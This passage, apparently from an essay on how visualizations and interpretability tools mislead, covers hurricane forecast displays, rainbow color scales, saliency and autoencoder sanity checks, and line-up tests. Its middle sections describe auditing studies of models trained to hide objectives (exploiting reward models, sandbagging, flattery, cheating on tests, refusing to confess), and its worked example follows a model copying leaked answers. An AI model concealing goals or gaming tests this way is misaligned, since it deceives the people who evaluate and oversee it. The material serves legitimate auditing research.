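An ensemble display avoids the growing outline of the cone, but it can mislead people into thinking that a place under a line is at greater risk than a place between two lines. The lines are a sample of the paths a storm might take, so both places can be equally likely to suffer damage. The density of the lines is a better guide to the risk.

In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 kilometers apart and asked which would suffer more damage. One rig was always closer to the center of the forecast and therefore at greater risk. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the closer rig lay on a track, and in 304 of 688 when the farther rig did.

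Since the students had to choose one rig, some might have used the line only to break what they saw as a tie. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 35 students and added the answer "equal damage", which the students gave in about a fifth of the trials. In the other trials, they still chose the farther rig 238 times out of 420 when it was on a track, compared with 1 out of 481 when it was not.

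Ensemble displays, such as forecasters' spaghetti plots, can also become hard to read when many lines are close together. Replacing the lines with a shaded band can hide an outlier or a split between two likely outcomes, and it brings back an outline that people may misinterpret. According to *Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward*, a review of research on such displays, every available way of showing a hurricane's path causes some misunderstanding.

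Forecasters, unlike these students, may learn to ignore individual lines. But specialists who read a feature page or a Hodoscope map also work from samples, and one vivid passage or isolated dot could draw more attention than it deserves.

### Rainbow colors and weather fronts

Many visualization researchers discourage rainbow color scales, which are common on scientific maps. On a temperature map, for example, 19.9 degrees might appear green and 20.1 degrees yellow, while 20.1 and 23 degrees both appear yellow. The smaller difference then looks like a boundary, and the larger one is hard to see.

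Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, measured how strongly different scales create such categories. The method samples 100 colors from a scale and merges neighbors that people tend to call by the same name. It then multiplies the number of remaining categories, *m*, by the average perceptual distance between them:

$$C = m \times \overline{\Delta E}$$

Jet, a standard rainbow color scale, has six categories with an average distance of 132.2, which multiplied together give a score of 793.2. A white-to-blue scale has two categories with a distance of 74.2, for a score of 148.4.

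Experiments on rainbow color scales have had more mixed results than the usual advice against them suggests. In a study by Borkin and colleagues, which Reda reviews, doctors diagnosed heart disease from artery scans more accurately when the colors ran from one hue to another through a neutral middle than when they formed a rainbow. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) asked people to pick the different map out of four colored ones. People were more accurate with scales that crossed many distinct color names, including rainbows, and the researchers found no evidence that these scales led people to infer false features.

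Reda's own experiments help explain the conflict. Online participants compared maps that could differ in their overall pattern or in small local details. Color scales with strong color categories helped people notice differences in the overall pattern but made them less likely to notice the small details. When participants could switch between two scales, they tended to choose the one that suited the feature they were looking for, and their performance improved.

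These results support the claim that rainbow scales create apparent boundaries, but not the stronger claim that people always mistake those boundaries for real ones. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) argue in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* that avoiding rainbow scales has become dogma. A doctor looking for a small abnormality has good reason to avoid them, but someone comparing the broad shapes of two weather systems might benefit from one.

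Boundaries drawn by experts can be unreliable too. In March 1991 the US National Meteorological Center invited meteorologists who had criticized its weather maps to try making some (Uccellini, Corfidi and colleagues, 1992, *Report on the Surface Analysis Workshop Held at the National Meteorological Center*). Everyone received the same observations and had 40 minutes to analyze a map of North America, then an hour to analyze either the Atlantic or the Pacific half of a Northern Hemisphere map.

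Participants placed the same Arctic front more than 300 kilometers apart over the northern Plains of the United States, where there were many weather stations. In Texas they disagreed about the number and location of fronts, and about whether one boundary was a front at all. West of the British Isles, three leading experts argued about whether a cold front was over Ireland or had re-formed farther west, and the locations they gave differed by 1,000 to 1,600 kilometers. Over the Pacific, where only a few ships had sent reports, the locations given for one system differed by about 1,300 kilometers.

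Some of this disagreement came from the short deadline. Participants could also propose their own symbols, so some of it was about what to call a boundary rather than where the air changed. And the weather did not always fit the model of fronts that Bjerknes and others had developed in Bergen. There was no correct map to score the others against, so the exercise measured only how much the experts differed. The center's analysts, whom many participants had criticized, generally placed fronts near the middle of the participants' range.

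Sanders, one of the experts in the argument over Ireland, later wrote in *A proposed method of surface map analysis* (1999) that analysts typically disagree about the existence, type and location of fronts, mainly because they do not first map the surface temperature. The National Weather Service also warns in a manual that skilled analysts can differ markedly, and describes collaboration between forecasting centers as a way to produce a consistent map.

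The finished weather map shows only one line, so a reader cannot tell that another expert would have drawn it hundreds of kilometers away. Circuit diagrams involve similar choices, since a researcher decides which features to group under a label such as "Texas". A t-SNE map can show a wide gap between groups that are barely separated in the original data. Color scales can also produce boundaries that look definite.

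### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues used an auditing game to test a harder task than predicting one neuron's response: finding a dangerous fault in a whole model. They used the same model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, which exploits biases in reward models, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

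Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. The successful teams' methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and searching the training data.

Sparse autoencoders clearly helped the search, but the game does not show that they were necessary. The three successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, and the training data contained direct evidence of what the model had learned. Giving every team the same data but only some teams feature tools would have isolated the tools' contribution. Four teams are also too few to separate the effects of access from differences in skill or luck.

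The fourth team's failure is still important because outside auditors often lack training data. In another auditing game that year, Taylor and colleagues asked people to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough. Games like these are hard to repeat, because people can't investigate the same model again once they know its secret. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

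### Comparing tools with AI investigators

AuditBench extends this approach to many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught half the models with example conversations and the other half with documents describing the behavior. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

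The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

The most successful tools changed how the agent prompted the model. One asked the model to continue ordinary text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. These tools were no better than plain chat when the agent had to write its own inputs. They worked much better when a helper model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results:

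| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internal activations were less successful. On average, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group.

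A sparse autoencoder did help the agent in one case, which involved models that were skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask more questions about policy. But it found the behavior in 15 runs with the text continuation tool and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so the tools may work less well on an unfamiliar model.

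A tool can reveal evidence of a model's hidden behavior without helping an agent identify it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was its hidden behavior, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

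Extra information from a tool could also make an investigation worse by distracting the agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the hidden behaviors. With honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

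These results are more about tools than displays, because the agent received lists of features and passages of text. The benchmark did not test whether a map, a feature page or an interactive graph would help a person notice the same clues. A person might have made better use of the features for programming contests, or been just as distracted by Petri's summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might also use the tools better.

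The benchmark is better evidence that a few successful cases are not enough to judge a tool. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool improved the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

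## Design principles for tools that reveal instead of mislead

A display can show a convincing pattern even when the network behind it has learned nothing, and people can't always notice this by studying the picture more carefully. Each of these ten principles guards against a particular error:

| Principle | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the display where there is nothing to find | Crediting the network with a pattern that comes from the method or the input | Repeating the computation for a random network |
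| Hide the real picture among decoys | Seeing structure in noise | Finding viewers who haven't seen the real picture |
| Count the looks | Mistaking the luckiest of many pictures for a discovery | Missing weak but real patterns |
| Hold back some data | Testing a guess on the data that suggested it | Having less data to explore |
| Compare with a simple baseline | Crediting an elaborate method with something a simple one can do | Building a second method well |
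| Link every summary to the raw record | Trusting a wrong label | Storing the records and protecting private ones |
| Show omissions and error | Treating a partial picture as complete | Crowding the display |
| Check that layouts are stable | Reading meaning into an accidental position | Computing many layouts |
| Save views that others can rerun | Relying on choices nobody can check | Keeping old data and software |
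| Put an intervention within reach | Mistaking a correlation for a cause | Running the model again, often many times |

### Run the display where there is nothing to find

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps look cleaner.

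In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The plain gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation barely did, even when the whole network was random.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. When applied to these networks, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which outlines objects without a neural network, produces similar images.

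People who judged the maps by eye could have missed some of these problems. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of 0, so their product is 0 whatever the network has learned, and the digit's shape always shows. In one such map of a bird, the outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, bore almost no relation to those in the original map.

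Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain these results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, which a trained network's map should also highlight. They designed tasks in which the maps of trained and random networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

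Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network, at least for some tasks. But someone who applies it to an ordinary photograph of a single object can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map for debugging a network has to depend on that network. They object that the check is too weak to rank methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed it on their tasks. Developers should run the check on cases where trained and random networks ought to produce different maps, and treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

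Feature browsers need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. At the largest size, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped.

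As a control, the trained model received random noise in place of each word, so no word had a consistent vector. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. But a random network preserves some of the regularity in its input, so an autoencoder can probably find a feature for the word "the" even though the network has learned nothing about language.

Features from random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

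$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p* is a token's share of the feature's total activation across its top examples. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, but in random models it did not. A feature page could display this number with almost no extra computation.

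Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores separated the two in one-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that the gap was also wider in their smallest models, and that useful concepts may be less sparse in chess than in language. They also accept that an autoencoder may be correctly describing the little that a random network does. Their result shows that a high average explanation score is poor evidence of learning, but individual features can have better support. For example, steering with the persona features changed a model's behavior.

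*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One version froze the encoder at random values, another froze the features' directions at random values, and a third let each direction move only until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to a model, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The third version is only partly random, because a direction at that limit can still have a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular direction learned in training.

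They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A browser for any of these autoencoders would have shown a page for every entry in its dictionary but not how many true features were missing.

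A browser could include a matching set of features from a random network, with the same kinds of pages and labels, so users could see how convincing meaningless results look. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so this is practical for small models.

### Hide the real picture among decoys

In 1954 researchers wanted to know whether a model of how galaxies cluster would produce a realistic photograph of the sky. Their assistants plotted about 2,700 imaginary galaxies by hand, using tables of random numbers, so that the researchers could compare the result with a real photographic plate. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) recounts this work and turns this kind of comparison into a formal test called the line-up.

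The researcher decides what the data would look like without the suspected pattern and generates 19 decoy datasets on that assumption, often by shuffling one column of a table. Software plots the decoys and the real data in the same way and puts the real plot in a random position among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the panel that looks most different. If the pattern doesn't exist, the viewer has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of picking the real data.

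More viewers make the test stricter. If *K* people choose independently, the probability that at least *k* of them pick the real panel by chance is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \binom{K}{j} \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^j \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-j}$$

The probability that at least three of five viewers pick the real panel by chance is about 0.1%. This figure is somewhat too low because it assumes that viewers choose independently, and a real panel that happens to look odd may attract several of them.

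A line-up test suits exploration because viewers don't have to know in advance what kind of pattern to look for. An ordinary statistical test requires the researcher to specify the pattern first, and a test designed after seeing the data is biased toward confirming the pattern the researcher saw. *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared the two methods and found that, where a conventional test exists, people using a line-up do about as well.

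Researchers can take the test themselves, but only once, because they will recognize the real picture the second time. A tool should therefore offer a line-up before it first displays the map. This takes little programming. In the R package nullabor, the function described in *The line-up protocol* draws 20 panels by default and places the real one at random.

Buja and colleagues also propose a training exercise called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. People look at a series of plots of random data and report any patterns, so they learn how often they see something that isn't there. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) introduced both methods to visualization researchers.

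It is hard to make fair decoys for a cluster on a t-SNE map. Shuffling each neuron's activations separately across the inputs destroys every relationship between neurons, so the real map may stand out even if its data form one smooth cloud. A researcher can make better decoys by sampling from a smooth cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then running t-SNE separately on each decoy with the same settings.

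Because t-SNE can produce clusters from pure noise, some decoys will probably appear clustered too. If viewers still pick the real map, its data probably contain more structure than the correlations alone would produce. The line-up doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are.

### Count the looks and hold back some data

A 5% risk of a false pattern may be tolerable for one picture. But if someone looks at 50 independent views, each with this risk, the probability of seeing at least one false pattern is

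$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Interactive software lets a person go through 50 views in a few minutes. A single view can also involve many comparisons, as Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*. Someone looking at a map with 30 clusters has many chances to find a suspicious one.

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked people to explore artificial data and write down any reliable observations. The researchers had created the data, so they knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the observations were false.

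That rate may not apply elsewhere. In *Odds and Insights* (2024), Sarma, Pu and colleagues object that participants had no reward for caution and saw no display of uncertainty, so they may have tried to report as many observations as possible. They also cite a study by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about data and were wrong at most 25% of the time. Open-ended exploration is closer to what safety researchers do with a map, though, and a researcher hoping for a publishable result may also have little incentive to be cautious.

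One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of looks grows. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values from *m* tests from smallest to largest. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real pattern. The procedure finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first *k* results. Here *q* is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate on average. Suppose that 50 views give *p*-values of 0.0004, 0.0018 and 0.03, with all the others above 0.05. With *q* at 5%, the first three thresholds are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so the researcher keeps two results. Without the correction, the third would have counted as a discovery too.

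This works only if the software also records the views that led to nothing. When Zgraggen and colleagues accounted for all the comparisons people had made, including unreported ones, the results were about as reliable as tests on a separate dataset. But the researchers had to translate observations into statistical tests by hand, and software can't easily tell whether someone who glanced at a map was making a comparison.

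There is also a case against policing exploration, associated with the statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory analysis as a free search in which the data can surprise the researcher. Buja and colleagues warn of "missed discovery", where an analyst tests only for expected patterns and never notices an unexpected one. A tool that penalizes every click could make this more likely.

Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. A blog post on Tukey's legacy, *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), rejects the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Even if the two involve the same kind of reasoning, researchers still need new data to test a guess.

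Splitting the data lets researchers explore freely and still run a strict test. The software hides half of the data at the start. Researchers can look at the other half as often as they like, write down their hypotheses and then open the hidden half once to test them. If they write down two hypotheses after looking at 50 views, they have to correct for only two tests.

The split has to keep related records in the same half, because two actions from the same run are likely to share coincidental features. Splitting also works less well for rare behavior. If only four runs contain the behavior and the software assigns each run at random, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four end up in the same half, leaving the researcher with no examples either for noticing the behavior or for testing it.

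### Baselines, raw records and visible gaps

A baseline can be as simple as a sorted table and a search box beside the map, using the same data. When researchers notice something on the map, they can check whether the table would have shown it too. Simple baselines, such as ordinary photographs and logistic regression, have done well in this field. However, developers have to put effort into the baseline, because almost any tool looks good compared with a badly designed table.

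Every label and summary should link to the record behind it, as the points on a Hodoscope map do. Users should open a random sample from a cluster, since the most typical or striking examples can mislead, as the top examples on a feature page can. They should also open some points outside the cluster to check whether the same behavior appears there under a different summary. Transcripts can contain private information, so developers may have to restrict who can open them.

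A display should also show what it leaves out. Attribution graphs do this with error nodes. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues offer a version of their map where each cell's size shows how many activations it averages, so readers can tell common patterns from rare ones. They also noticed that the people in the map had a uniform skin color, which they suspected came from the training photographs. A note beside the map on the source of its images would help readers consider that explanation.

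Sarma and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty leads to better decisions. Their 180 participants looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time and decided which regions were profitable overall. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores. Participants won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable but lost 150 for doing so wrongly. One group saw only a dot for each store. The others saw the average with either an interval or a curve showing its uncertainty.

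People who saw intervals wrongly marked 14% to 15% of the charts as profitable, and those who saw curves wrongly marked 10% to 13%. Both groups made fewer of these errors than an uncorrected statistical rule, which ignored the number of charts, but more than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The group that saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected rule. Showing uncertainty helped, but people who saw it still did not become noticeably stricter as the number of charts increased.

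The software can estimate some kinds of uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random samples of the data. It can't estimate the effect of data that nobody collected, so a plain description of the sample is still necessary.

### Stable layouts, saved views and interventions

Carter and colleagues traced paths across their atlas, including one from water to beaches to rocky cliffs. They caution that they drew these paths on the flat map afterward and don't necessarily know what they correspond to in the original space. A path that disappears when the random start or the number of neighbors changes is probably an accident of the layout.

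Software can check whether a layout is stable by computing it many times and measuring how many of each point's neighbors stay the same. It could then fade the points whose neighbors keep changing. When Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on ImpossibleBench with ten different layouts, the position of the first cheating action on the review list had a standard deviation of only 1, so the result did not depend on a single layout. Stability is still weak evidence that a cluster is real, because t-SNE can exaggerate the same gap every time.

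A saved view should record the data, filters, settings, random seed and software version, so that another researcher can reproduce the view and change one choice at a time. Docent's Analysis Plans do this for transcripts. Transluce makes the plans read-only in the web interface, so users have to edit the script to change the analysis, which leaves a record of the new steps.

Finally, researchers should be able to test an apparent cause on the same screen where they notice it, as Neuronpedia's steering controls and Docent's edited reruns already allow. The software should also run a control, such as steering by the same amount in a random direction, because any large change to a network's activations may alter its output.

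### One suspicious cluster from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator plans to use the kind of map Hodoscope draws and has transcripts from five coding models that each attempted the same 200 tasks once. Before opening the map, the evaluator sets aside 100 of the tasks, along with every model's runs on them.

On the map of the other 100 tasks, the evaluator checks each model's coloring and writes down four suspicious clusters. The reddest cluster contains 60 actions by model B, with summaries such as "Read a cached file" and "For checking expected results".

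The evaluator opens 12 of these actions at random. In eight, the agent read the expected answers in a folder left over from an earlier test and copied them into its code. In the other four, it read an ordinary error log. The cluster mixes cheating with routine work, so the evaluator narrows its definition to actions in which the agent copied the answers.

Next, the software redraws the map ten times with different random starts, and most of the 60 actions stay together each time. In the original vectors, before projection, about eight of a typical action's ten nearest neighbors are also in the cluster. The cluster is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the layout.

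The map's colors don't show statistical significance, so the evaluator adds a line-up that places the real map among 19 decoys. To make each decoy, the software keeps the layout, shuffles the model names among the five runs of each task, and recalculates the colors. The evaluator had chosen the reddest of five real maps, so each decoy is also the reddest of the five maps from its shuffle.

Four of five colleagues who have not seen the map pick the real one. If they were guessing independently, at least four would pick it about 0.003% of the time. The models almost certainly behave differently, but a harmless difference in style could produce this result.

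The evaluator now opens the hidden half of the data. In 15 tasks, exactly one model copied the answers, and in nine of these it was model B. No task had more than one. If all five models were equally likely to do it, the probability that model B would account for at least nine would be

$$\sum_{j=9}^{15} \binom{15}{j} \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^j \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^{15-j} \approx 0.0008$$

The evaluator tested four hypotheses on these data, so a simple correction multiplies this probability by four, giving about 0.003. Another hypothesis was that model B repeats failed commands more often than the other models. In 15 tasks, exactly one model repeated a failed command, and in four of those it was model B. Chance alone would produce four or more such tasks 35% of the time, so the evaluator drops that hypothesis.

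A text search for the folder's name finds 55 of the original 60 actions, plus a few that the map had placed elsewhere. A table of the most common commands doesn't reveal the problem, because every model reads files constantly. The map was therefore of some use in finding the idea, but the search is a better way to monitor future runs.

Model B might have solved these tasks without the answers. The evaluator runs it ten more times on each of the nine tasks with the folder in place, and the model passes 63 of the 90 runs. With the folder removed, it passes 27 of 90. With an unrelated folder removed instead, as a control, it passes 62 of 90.

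This confirms that the leaked answers raised the model's score on those tasks. If the model had still passed about 63 runs without the folder, the evaluator would have had to drop that claim, even though the model did copy the answers.

### When the principles conflict

Designers often leave uncertainty out of a display on purpose, according to a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, because they expect it to clutter the picture or confuse the audience, or because they can't quantify it usefully. These concerns are reasonable, but leaving uncertainty out can make people overconfident. A good compromise is to keep the main display simple and show the one kind of uncertainty that matters most for the user's decision. For a cluster, this might be how often it reappears in new layouts.

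More detail doesn't always help. The dots in the profit experiment contained all the information participants needed to estimate the uncertainty, but the people who saw only dots made the worst decisions. Users need a good summary as well as the raw records to check it against.

Strict corrections for the number of looks at the data reduce false alarms but hide some real problems. The right balance depends on how bad each kind of error is. Sarma and colleagues point out that in monitoring, missing an important event may be much worse than investigating a few false alarms. A reviewer deciding which transcripts to open can follow up weak patterns, since each one may take only a few minutes to rule out. The same reviewer should require much stronger evidence before publicly accusing a model of cheating.

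Fixed layouts help people remember where things are and discuss the same cluster with colleagues, but they make arbitrary positions seem meaningful. The software can open with one saved layout and offer several others beside it.

Easy interventions can also undermine the rule about counting looks. A researcher who moves a steering control through 20 strengths and reports only the one that worked has made 20 attempts, even though each took a second. The software should log all of them. The researcher can then choose one strength, test it on new prompts, and compare the results with steering in a random direction.
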